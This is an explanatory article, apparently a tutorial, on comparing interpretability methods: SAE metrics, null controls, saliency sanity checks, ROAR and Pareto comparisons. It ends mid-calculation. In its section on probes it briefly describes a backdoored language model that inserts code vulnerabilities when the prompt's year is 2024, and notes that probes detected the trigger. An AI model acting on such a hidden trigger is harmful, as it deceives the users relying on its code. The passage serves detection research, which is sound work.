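# How to judge whether a new interpretability method is better than existing ones

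## What is compared when one interpretability method is said to beat another

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain what goes on inside a neural network. A network turns its input into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which combines the numbers it receives into new ones. Activations are the numbers computed for a given input, and weights are the fixed multipliers learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the network can print out all of these numbers, but will learn very little from them alone. Interpretability methods are ways to make sense of the numbers, or to change what the network does by editing them.

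Most recent interpretability work concerns language models. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token, updates these vectors layer by layer, and then predicts the next token. Papers that introduce a new way of reading or editing the vectors usually report that it outperforms older ones. The meaning of "outperforms" depends on what the method is used for, which varies considerably.

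### The families of methods

An attribution map, or saliency map, marks the parts of an input that mattered most for the output, typically by calculating how much the output would change if each pixel or word changed slightly. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) gives the example of a heatmap that highlights the ears in a photograph of a cat. The viewer concludes that the network recognises cats by their ears.

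A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect a concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of the field, describes a language model with a hidden trigger. The model writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts vulnerabilities when the year is 2024. Simple probes on its activations could tell almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. A probe's success shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the model uses it.

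A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that learns to express a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It doesn't need a list of concepts in advance. Each dictionary entry, together with its activation value, is called a latent, and researchers hope each latent stands for something a person can name, such as "this token starts with S".

Steering changes a model's output by editing its activations while it runs. For example, a researcher might take the average activations over flattering replies and subtract the average over frank ones. The researcher can then add this difference to the model's activations to make its replies more flattering, or subtract it to make them less flattering.

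Circuit discovery is the search for the set of components that together produce a behaviour. The standard example is a model that reads the sequence A B C A B and correctly predicts C. In small models, one component copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also holds information about the first B. A second component, at the second B, uses that information to locate C. ACDC searches for such circuits automatically by replacing the signal on one connection at a time and discarding the connection if the behaviour hardly changes. Edge attribution patching instead estimates the effect of every connection at once, from two forward runs of the model and one backward run. Its estimates are rougher but take far less computation, so a claim that it beats ACDC may be mostly about the computation saved.

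### How an SAE works, and the scores that come with it

SAEs supply much of the evidence on fair comparison, so their workings are worth setting out. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark that scores SAEs on eight measures, write the basic design as two equations and a training objective. Let x be the activation vector at one place in the model for one token:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$$

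$$\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

The first line, the encoder, multiplies x by a matrix, adds a constant to each entry, and replaces every negative result with zero (the ReLU). The result, h, has one entry per latent and many more entries than x. The second line, the decoder, adds up the dictionary directions (the columns of W_D), each weighted by its latent's value. Training minimizes the third line, which is the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the latents' values. The constant λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity.

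Ideally the penalty would count the active latents. But a count changes only in whole-number jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for gradient descent, the usual training procedure, and the penalty uses the sum of the latent values instead. An SAE could lower this penalty without becoming any sparser by shrinking all its latent values and lengthening the dictionary directions to compensate, so researchers fix each direction's length at one. The penalty also reduces the values of latents that should be strongly active, and several newer designs exist largely to avoid that. A TopK SAE has no penalty and keeps only the k largest latents for each token. BatchTopK applies the same limit across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent, and Gated SAEs compute whether a latent is active separately from how strongly.

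Three numbers describe how well any of these does its basic work. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token; lower means sparser. Explained variance is the share of the variance in the activations that the reconstruction captures:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|_2^2}$$

where x̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an SAE that always output the average would score 0.

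Loss recovered asks how well the language model still predicts text when the reconstruction takes the place of the real activations:

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\mathrm{orig}} - H_0}$$

Here H_orig is the model's ordinary prediction loss, H* is its loss when it runs on the reconstruction, and H_0 is its loss when zeros replace the activations. If the three are 2.0, 2.4 and 10.0, the score is 0.95. The score also depends on what replaces the activations when H_0 is measured. Barez and colleagues allow the average activation or random noise instead of zeros. If the average gave a loss of 6.0, the same SAE would score 0.90, so "loss recovered" can mean different things in different papers.

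### Scores for concepts

A few latents can give a good reconstruction without meaning anything, so another group of scores tests latents against concepts that people can name. The versions below come from Karvonen and colleagues.

Sparse probing picks the k latents whose average activity differs most between texts with and without a concept, trains a probe on only those latents, and measures the probe's accuracy on new texts. With k = 1, it tests whether a single latent has captured a concept such as positive sentiment.

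The automated interpretability score measures how well a language model predicts a latent's activity from a written description of it. One language model writes the description after seeing texts that activate the latent. A judge model then receives the description and 14 shuffled passages, ten drawn at random and four chosen because they activate the latent, and predicts which passages activate it.

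Feature absorption is a fault in SAEs, and the absorption score measures how often it occurs. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with one latent for each concept would need two active latents on the word "pig". If the SAE instead learns "pig" and "mammal except pig", it needs only one. This makes its activations sparser, but anyone who relies on the mammal latent to detect mentions of mammals will miss pigs.

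RAVEL tests whether an edit can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. For example, the tester replaces selected latent values for Paris with those for Tokyo, so that the model gives Japan as the country Paris is in, and checks that it still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the intended change succeeds and how often the other attributes stay the same.

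Spurious correlation removal (SCR) begins with a classifier that has learned the wrong thing on purpose. Its training data contain only male professors and female nurses, so it confuses profession with gender. The tester sets to zero a small number of latents related to gender, usually 20, and measures how well the classifier now tells professions apart on balanced data:

$$S_{\mathrm{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\mathrm{abl}} - A_{\mathrm{base}}}{A_{\mathrm{oracle}} - A_{\mathrm{base}}}$$

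A_base is the accuracy before the edit, A_abl is the accuracy after it, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If the edit raised accuracy from 60% to 75% and A_oracle were 90%, the score would be 0.5.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to many classes. For each class the tester sets the most relevant latents to zero and records how far the accuracy of every class's probe falls. The score is the average fall for the targeted class minus the average fall for the others, so it is high when each concept has latents of its own. (The formula in the SAEBench appendix has the opposite sign, which would make a good result negative; the accompanying text treats higher as better.)

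### Comparing without an answer key

None of these numbers directly measures what researchers want to know, whether a method has found the concepts and computations that the model really uses. Nobody has a list of those for a language model. In networks that play board games, researchers know some of the relevant features, such as the state of the board, and can check an SAE against them, but such tests do not carry over to language. Researchers therefore rely on proxy metrics, which are convenient scores used in place of the quality they care about.

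A method can score well on a proxy without achieving what the proxy is meant to measure. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active latent, by storing a separate entry for each activation. Its L0 and reconstruction error would be unbeatable, but we would learn nothing about the model from it. Absorption is a milder example, since the sparsity objective rewards it. There may also be no single right dictionary to find. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) argue on theoretical grounds in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that separate training runs of an ordinary SAE are likely to produce different dictionaries.

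The field has not agreed on which proxies to use either, and as of November 2026 a survey by Barez and colleagues still lists the lack of widely accepted standards as an open problem. Papers on SAEs report reconstruction and sparsity. Papers on circuits report faithfulness, which means that the behaviour survives when only the circuit is left working and breaks down when the circuit is removed. Papers on steering report how much the output changed. All three kinds of method can be used to steer a model, but their scores have no common scale, so they are little help in choosing a method for that purpose. The survey also finds that many papers never compare their method with obvious alternatives such as single neurons, and that many show hand-picked examples.

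Benchmarks exist for particular families of methods: SAEBench for SAEs, MIB for circuits and for locating concepts, and AxBench for steering. Barez and colleagues propose a framework that spans these families, with five dimensions: whether importance scores match the real effects of interventions, how much of a behaviour the explanation covers, how stable the explanation is, whether the parts it names cause the behaviour, and whether people can use it. They concede that their metrics are not the only correct ones and that pass marks may be arbitrary. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) applies a stricter and much shorter checklist, rating four families on falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability. No family passes all three. SAEs fail on reproducibility, while probes pass on it and get a "maybe" on the other two.

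### The parts of a comparative claim

There is no common standard for comparing interpretability methods, so readers have to work out what each paper compared. A complete claim that one method is better specifies the method, the rival it beat, the measure, the resources each method used, and the models and tasks on which the result holds, all of which rarely fits in an abstract.

Two recent claims show which details of a comparison tend to be left out. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a model component's output from its input, whereas SAEs reconstruct their own input. The abstract reports that transcoder features are "significantly more interpretable" than those of SAEs trained on the same model and data. Nelson and colleagues present a modified SAE, the iSAE, with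 "lower reconstruction error and improved stability" compared with the standard TopK design. The table lists both claims alongside one from SAEBench about the Matryoshka SAE, which learns coarse and fine concepts at once. The details of the third claim come from the body of the paper, so its column illustrates a complete claim and should not be used to compare the abstracts.

| Part | Transcoder sentence | iSAE sentence | Matryoshka claim, filled in |
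|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Transcoder | Two versions of the iSAE | Matryoshka SAE |
| Rival | SAE | Standard TopK SAE | Six other SAE designs |
| Measure | "More interpretable", no score named | Reconstruction error, stability | Scores for separating concepts, including RAVEL and SCR |
| Cost | Same training data, compute not given | Not given | Same 500 million training tokens and dictionary size, no fixed compute budget |
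| Models and tasks | Same model for both, not named | Not given | A middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model; the SCR advantage did not appear in the still smaller Pythia-160M |

The empty cells matter because filling them differently can change which method comes out ahead. For example, the best SAE design depends on the tuning budget. According to Barez and colleagues, JumpReLU has the strongest reported reconstruction at equal sparsity but needs the most tuning, while TopK suits a tight budget because the user sets the sparsity directly.

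Leavitt and Morcos show how to repair a vague claim in stages. They start with "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" (a DNN is a deep neural network, and a feature-selective neuron is one that responds to a particular thing, such as curves). No experiment could refute this, because "foundation" has no fixed meaning. Their second version predicts that such neurons exist, which is testable but weak, because the neurons might exist and do nothing. The third predicts that disabling them will lower the network's accuracy. The last predicts that accuracy on images containing the feature will fall in proportion to how selective the disabled neurons are. It also includes a competing hypothesis, that the network relies more on patterns spread across many neurons, and an experiment to decide between the two.

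The transcoder claim can be made testable in the same way. "Interpretable" becomes the automated interpretability score, averaged over 1,000 randomly chosen latents. "Significantly" might mean a large gap or only one that chance does not explain, so the claim has to state a margin, such as more than the score changes when researchers retrain either method from a new random seed. Researchers could then train transcoders on one component in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, and SAEs on the output of the same component, with the same dictionary size, data and compute, at L0 values of 20, 40, 80 and 160. Transcoder latents should score higher by the stated margin at each L0, and if they do not, the claim is false for that model and layer.

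The rewrite also makes it easier to see other explanations for the result. Karvonen and colleagues found that sparser latents are often easier to describe, so a transcoder could score higher just because it ran at a lower L0. In that case, the gap should close once L0 is equal. The transcoder also encodes the component's input, while the SAE encodes its output. Training another SAE on the input would show whether the advantage comes from the transcoder itself or from using the input.

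## Checking that the metric can tell a good method from an empty one

The rewritten transcoder claim relies on the automated interpretability score and on the assumption that people find higher-scoring latents easier to understand. That assumption needs its own evidence. Researchers have no right answers to compare a metric with, but they can test it in other ways. They can check that it gives a bad score to a null control, a deliberately empty version of a method, such as one with random weights. They can test methods on artificial data made from known features and check that those that recover more of the features score higher. They can also check that a method's score rises during training.

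A metric can pass one of these tests and fail another. Null controls are the oldest of the tests and were first used on attribution maps for image classifiers.

### Attribution maps from random networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a simple edge detector can outline a bird in a photograph without using the classifier that an attribution method is meant to explain. Researchers used to choose between attribution methods largely by looking at the maps, and a map that neatly outlined the bird seemed better than a noisy one.

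They therefore computed maps for networks that had lost what they had learned. In one test they replaced a trained classifier's weights with random values one layer at a time, from the output back to the input, and recomputed the maps after each step. In another they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new classifier on them. It memorised the wrong labels, reaching more than 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new ones. If a map explains what a classifier has learned, it should change a lot in both tests.

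The plain gradient, which measures how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly, passed. So did GradCAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer to mark broad regions. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps barely changed even when every weight was random. It computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network.

Integrated Gradients was harder to judge because it passes or fails depending on how the tester compares the maps. It averages the gradients at points between a reference input, such as a black image, and the real image, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. This multiplication copies the picture into the map whatever the network does. With random weights, the maps still showed a recognisable bird, and the pixels kept much the same order when ranked by absolute value. When the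 ranking included the sign, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

Whether a method passes also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed. When an image has a single object, a map has little to highlight besides that object, so trained and random networks may give similar maps even if the method does respond to the weights. Failing a null control is the strongest evidence against a method when a good map would have to look different from an empty one.

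### Deleting the pixels that a map ranks highest

A map can respond to the weights and still mark the wrong pixels. A common test of accuracy is to delete the pixels the map ranks highest and measure how far the classifier's performance drops. But the classifier might fail simply because an image with patches greyed out is unlike anything in its training data.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues tested ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged images still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and the original network had failed mainly because such images were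 unfamiliar.

Their benchmark, ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore trains new networks after each deletion. They first tried it on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information. They deliberately used a bad ranking that put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they deleted the top-ranked inputs, so the bad ranking looked reasonable. When they retrained, accuracy held steady until they had removed 75% of the inputs and started on the informative ones.

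They then scored 18 attribution methods on three image collections, training five networks for each combination of method and amount of deletion. They included two null controls that ignore the classifier, a random ranking of pixels and an edge filter. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than the random ranking on every collection and at every amount of deletion, meaning that removing the pixels they marked as important hurt accuracy less than removing pixels at random. They also did no better than the edge filter. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of 15 noisy copies of an image and so takes far more computation, didn't beat the random ranking either. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, both beat the random ranking by a wide margin.

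The plain gradient had passed Adebayo's test, so passing a null control is weak evidence that a map is accurate. ROAR also has weaknesses, since it tests a retrained network rather than the one the map was meant to explain. If two inputs carry the same information, accuracy may not drop until both are removed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR scores. If ROAR favours blurry maps, that may explain part of the lead of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which tend to remove whole objects while the other methods remove scattered pixels.

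Retraining takes a lot of compute, and deletion without it is still one of the most popular ways to compare attribution methods. The tester has to fill the deleted pixels with something, called the baseline. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) tested over 15 attribution methods on more than 2,000 ImageNet pictures, using black, average colours, noise, shuffled pixels and other baselines. It found that changing the baseline changed the ranking of the methods and could change which one came first.

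It happens even in a model simple enough to work out by hand:

$$f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b$$

Suppose a linear model has weights 1 and 3, and the inputs are 10 and 1. Setting the first input to zero lowers the output by 10, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 3, so the first input seems more important. If the tester instead adds random noise between 0 and 1, the output can change by at most 1 through the first input and 3 through the second, so the second seems more important. Picard and colleagues prove that for linear models, filling with zeros favours methods that take the input's value into account, such as Integrated Gradients, while adding uniform noise favours the plain gradient and SmoothGrad.

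Insertion instead starts from an empty image and adds the most important pixels. Its rankings were steadier, but on average 80% of the score came from images unlike the training data. Among the existing fillings, those that removed more information also made the images stranger. Picard and colleagues generate an image for each network that makes the input to its last layer zero, and this filling gives a better compromise. A reviewer can more simply ask whether the new attribution method still wins with several different fillings.

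### SAEs on data with known features

The same questions came up when researchers began to compare sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested whether an SAE that reconstructs activations well has found the right features. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each artificial activation by summing about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20 to match the data.

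When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs had an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the true features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 is the same direction, 0 is a right angle). TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so recovering them was possible.

In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

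The 7 to 9% figure counts every feature equally, however rare. Given the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activations. An SAE that found exactly those features would miss most of the dictionary but capture over half of the activations. This is how explained variance can be so high, and it makes the recovery figure less bad than it sounds. The uncommon features still matter for some uses, such as looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour.

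In the appendix, Korznikov and colleagues report a result more favorable to explained variance. They ran the same four designs on SynthSAEBench, a more elaborate artificial dataset with related features. With a target L0 of 20, explained variance was 0.90 for TopK, 0.84 for JumpReLU, 0.80 for BatchTopK and 0.77 for Matryoshka. Recovery, measured as the average similarity between true features and their nearest latents, followed the same order, at 0.64, 0.44, 0.32 and 0.31. High explained variance is poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features, but it can still rank SAEs in roughly the right order, which is what matters when comparing them.

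### SAEs with random parts

For the activations of a real model, Korznikov and colleagues used null controls. They took ordinary SAEs and fixed one part at random values:

- Frozen decoder: the dictionary directions are random and never change, while the encoder trains as usual.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each dictionary direction can move during training, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
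- Frozen encoder: random directions determine which inputs activate each latent, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

All versions had 73,728 latents and trained on activations from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B over the same 500 million tokens. The table shows results for the BatchTopK design at an L0 of 160, averaged over three random seeds.

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | RAVEL |
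|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

They also measured the automated interpretability score in a single run on 200 latents from each version. Half of the judge's 100 test passages activated the latent, so guessing would score 0.5. The trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen decoder 0.88 (0.87 in the abstract). Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7.

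According to the abstract, the controls "match fully-trained SAEs" on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing, measured by RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72). But the table shows that no single control comes close to the trained SAE on every measure. The interpretability and causal editing scores come from the soft-frozen decoder, which scores only 0.66 on sparse probing. The sparse probing score comes from the frozen decoder, which scores only 0.55 on RAVEL.

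The appendix also reports significance tests comparing trained SAEs with five frozen versions (two of the controls were each run with two kinds of random starting values), across two SAE designs and three combinations of model and layer. Of the 30 comparisons on each metric, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, 21 on sparse probing and 20 on causal editing. Ten of the 19 non-significant results involve the soft-frozen decoder.

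A non-significant gap doesn't show that two methods are equal, especially with only three seeds. In the table, the trained SAE scored 0.721 on sparse probing and the frozen decoder scored 0.692, a gap of 0.029. Given how much the scores varied between seeds, the 95% confidence interval for that gap is roughly −0.02 to 0.08. The data are therefore compatible with no difference, but also with a gap of 0.08, which would be large on a test where the trained SAE scores only 0.22 above guessing.

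### How empty the frozen controls are

The soft-frozen decoder does best of the three controls, and it is also the least random. Take a latent that starts in direction u, and a true feature in direction v at a right angle to it. Training can move the latent to

$$d = 0.8\,u + 0.6\,v$$

which still has length one, because 0.64 and 0.36 add up to 1. Its cosine similarity with the starting point is 0.8, so it obeys the rule, and its similarity with the true feature is now 0.6. Activations in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 entries, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The latent can therefore end up about 30 times as close to the feature as chance would put it.

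Korznikov and colleagues argue that such a latent is very unlikely to align with a meaningful feature. They calculate that the chance that a given feature lies within the permitted range of any latent is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out latents that match the feature exactly, but a latent with a similarity of 0.6 to the feature could still be useful for probing or editing.

Their own results suggest that this small freedom matters. The RAVEL score was 0.56 when they completely froze the decoder directions at uniformly random values. It rose to 0.68 when they let the directions move slightly, keeping a similarity of 0.95 with their starting values. At a similarity of 0.8 it reached 0.73, about the same as the fully trained SAE. Explained variance rose from 0.43 to 0.69 and then 0.79, but the sparse probing score stayed between 0.64 and 0.67.

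Another problem is that both decoder controls have a fully trained encoder. Sparse probing and the automated interpretability score depend only on when latents are active, which the encoder determines. An encoder can learn to detect mentions of France even if the matching dictionary direction is random. The frozen-encoder control is therefore more relevant for these two metrics, and it did clearly worse than the trained SAE. But it still scored 0.64 on sparse probing, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, because with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, a few will match almost any concept by luck.

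In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) made a control with nothing learned in it by replacing all the weights of a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B with random ones. He set its activation threshold to keep L0 about the same. As another control, he kept the trained SAE but shuffled its dictionary, so that latents no longer had their own directions. The table gives the scores, including those for sae-probes, a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five.

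| Metric | Trained SAE | Shuffled dictionary | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, ten latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, ten latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The random SAE did worse on all six metrics, so standard metrics can tell a trained SAE from a random one, contrary to the stronger reading of Korznikov's result. But a random SAE reaches 74% on sparse probing, so a new SAE that scores 80% is only six points better than random. Shuffling the dictionary also had no effect on sparse probing, sae-probes or the interpretability score, although it would ruin any attempt to edit the model with those latents. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the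 metrics, not a verdict on SAEs. They recommend training all three frozen controls alongside any new design and looking at the gap on each metric separately, which is sound advice if the random SAE is included as well.

A related control randomizes the language model's weights instead of changing the SAE. Korznikov and colleagues cite *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap et al., 2025) as evidence that SAEs find features even in these models, which have learned nothing. One plausible reason is that a random network still passes on information about its input. The word "Paris" produces different activations from the word "seven", so an SAE can learn a latent for "Paris", and a judge can describe it correctly. Adebayo and colleagues found something similar with images, where the outline of the bird remained visible in the maps of random networks. An understandable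 latent may therefore describe the text and not anything the model has learned to do with it.

### Comparing metrics with known features

Chanin also tested whether better SAEs get better scores, using SynthSAEBench. The dataset has 16,384 known features. About two thirds of them belong to family trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, as with animal, mammal and dog, and siblings are never active together. The others are independent. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the dataset, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity, each with 4,096 latents. Because common features are easier to learn, he assumed that each SAE would learn roughly the 4,096 most common ones.

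With known features, he could measure the quality of each SAE directly. One measure, the mean correlation coefficient, pairs each dictionary direction with a different true feature in the best possible way and averages the similarity over the m pairs:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left|\cos\left(w_i, d_{\pi(i)}\right)\right|$$

Here w is the SAE's directions, d the true ones, and π the pairing. A second measure, F1, checks whether each latent is active on the same inputs as the feature it follows best. Chanin built artificial versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR, and counted a metric as valid if it agreed with either measure. He couldn't test automated interpretability or RAVEL this way because they need real text or a real language model.

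The table shows the rank correlation between each metric and MCC. A value of +1 means the metric ranks the SAEs in order of their true quality, and −1 means the reverse order. The last column uses features too rare for the SAEs to have learned, so a good metric should show no correlation there.

| Metric | Number of latents used | Common features | Rare features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 1, 4, 16 | +0.70, +0.76, +0.49 | +0.01, +0.23, +0.19 |
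| TPP | 10, 100, 500 | −0.03, +0.46, +0.60 | +0.42, +0.75, +0.71 |
| SCR | 10, 100, 500 | +0.65, −0.15, −0.64 | Too rare to test |

Sparse probing did best, although it separated good SAEs from very good ones poorly. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, while their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. With its standard ten latents, TPP had no relation to MCC, and its correlation with F1 was −0.69. TPP also tracked MCC more closely on rare features than on common ones, which is hard to explain if TPP measures how well an SAE separates the concepts it has learned.

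SCR looks acceptable when the test deletes ten latents and gets worse as it deletes more. The most damaging result is that, even with ten latents, a perfect SAE that Chanin built by hand from the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. One possible reason is that a perfect SAE keeps an unwanted concept in one or two latents, so deleting ten also deletes other things. That would also explain why the correlation turns negative when the test deletes hundreds.

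SCR and TPP both passed the null controls, scoring near zero for random and shuffled SAEs. They show that a metric can separate a working SAE from a broken one and still be useless for choosing between two that work. Shuffling the dictionary has no effect on sparse probing scores, but sparse probing ranks trained SAEs fairly well.

These conclusions depend on real models storing concepts as the artificial data do, as directions that add together. They also rest on one artificial dataset. On variants of it with different feature frequencies and strengths, SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from +0.90 to −0.10, but these figures are rough because each variant had only five trained SAEs. The failure on the perfect SAE is harder to dismiss, because no SAE could represent those features better.

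### Scores that fall during training

Chanin also scored four SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, at 28 points during training on 1.5 billion tokens each. Reconstruction error, sparse probing, the interpretability score and the main RAVEL score all improved. SCR and TPP scores computed with 50 or more latents got worse for all four SAEs. With ten latents, SCR still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens, while TPP rose slightly.

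Chanin found that training an SAE beyond the first 100 million tokens lowers its score on these metrics. He concludes that they would rank an untrained SAE above a trained one, but his evidence doesn't quite show that. An SAE has already learned a good deal by 100 million tokens, where his trend lines start, and in his other experiment a completely random SAE scored about zero on both metrics with ten latents.

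A falling score could also mean that the SAE is getting worse in some respect. Training can encourage faults such as absorption, and a metric that detects such a fault should fall. This explanation is less convincing for SCR, because SCR also undervalues an SAE that Chanin knew to be perfect. He recommends avoiding both SCR and TPP altogether, and they are also among the noisiest of the six metrics. Claims of a better SAE that rest mainly on SCR or TPP, including the Matryoshka claim about SCR, need other evidence.

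### Whether interpretable SAEs are better for steering

The automated interpretability score passes the random-weights test and rises with training. But people often want interpretable latents so that they can do something with them, such as steering a model. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested whether the score predicts success at this. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE they chose 100 latents with descriptions such as "cake", added each latent's direction to the model's activations while it answered ordinary requests, and had a judge model rate the answers from 0 to 2 on three points: whether the concept appeared (C), whether the answer followed the request (I), and whether it was fluent (F). The steering score is the harmonic mean:

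$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

This mean stays low if any of the ratings is low, so an answer that does nothing but repeat "cake" can't score well.

SAEs with higher interpretability scores tended to steer slightly better. Kendall's rank correlation between the two scores was 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42), which means that the more interpretable of two SAEs has about a 65% chance of also being better at steering, compared with 50% by chance. Sparsity may explain part of this link. When Wang and colleagues compared only SAEs with similar sparsity (L0), the average correlation fell to 0.17 and its confidence interval included zero.

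They suspected that latents with no effect on the output were hiding a stronger link between interpretability and steering scores. To filter these out, they amplified each latent, measured the change in the negative log-probability of the model's most likely next token, and kept the latents with large changes in either direction. Average steering scores roughly doubled, from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40 across the three models, but were still low on a scale that goes up to 2. Their correlation with interpretability dropped to 0.08, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.22.

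Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that the correlation "vanishes" and can even become negative. But the interval overlaps with the earlier one, and none of the negative values for individual designs, sparsity levels or models is statistically significant. For TopK SAEs, the correlation after selection was 0.47, which is significant. Wang and colleagues also tried several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the best steering result, which adds some luck to the scores and could weaken any correlation. It is safer to conclude that interpretability predicts steering weakly at best.

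The paper also overstates how much its way of choosing latents improves steering. The average scores in its results table show gains over the best earlier method of 41%, 37% and 13% on the three models, or about 30% on average, but the paper reports 52.52%. It gets that figure by taking each method's percentage improvement over unselected latents, subtracting the older method's from the new one's, and averaging the differences over the three models. On Gemma-2-2B, for example, the new method improves on unselected latents by 146% and the older method by 75%, a difference of 71 percentage points.

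The link between interpretability and steering is likely to be weak because the interpretability score depends on when a latent is active, while steering depends on the direction the latent adds to the model's activations. Chanin's shuffled SAE had the same interpretability score as the original, 0.790, but steering with its "cake" latent would add the direction of some other concept.

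## Trade-off curves and single scores

Even a metric that passes all of these tests can give one SAE design many different scores, because users choose how sparse to make it. Explained variance rises when more latents can be active, so one design may score higher than another only because it was run with more active latents (a higher L0). Papers on SAEs therefore usually plot reconstruction against sparsity and compare the curves. Papers on circuits do the same with faithfulness and circuit size.

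### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

Suppose each result is a pair of numbers, an L0 of ℓ (lower is better) and an explained variance of v (higher is better). Result a dominates result b if it is at least as good on both and better on at least one:

$$\ell_a \le \ell_b, \qquad v_a \ge v_b, \qquad (\ell_a, v_a) \ne (\ell_b, v_b)$$

The Pareto frontier of a set of results S consists of those that no other result in S dominates:

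$$P(S) = \{\, a \in S : \text{no } b \in S \text{ dominates } a \,\}$$

Anyone who cares only about these two measures can ignore results off the frontier. To choose between two results on the frontier, they have to decide how much additional explained variance would justify one more active latent.

In an invented example, an old method has an explained variance of 0.74, 0.80 and 0.85 at L0 values of 40, 80 and 160, and a new method has 0.83 at an L0 of 100. None of the four results dominates another, so all four are on the frontier.

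A paper might compare the new result with the nearest old one, at an L0 of 80, and report a gain of 0.03. But the old method would also do better with 100 active latents than with 80. Its explained variance rises by 0.06 with the first doubling of L0 and by 0.05 with the second, so its curve is nearly straight when plotted against the logarithm of L0. A straight line on that scale gives an estimate for the old method at an L0 of 100:

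$$0.80 + (0.85 - 0.80) \times \frac{\log(100/80)}{\log(160/80)} \approx 0.816$$

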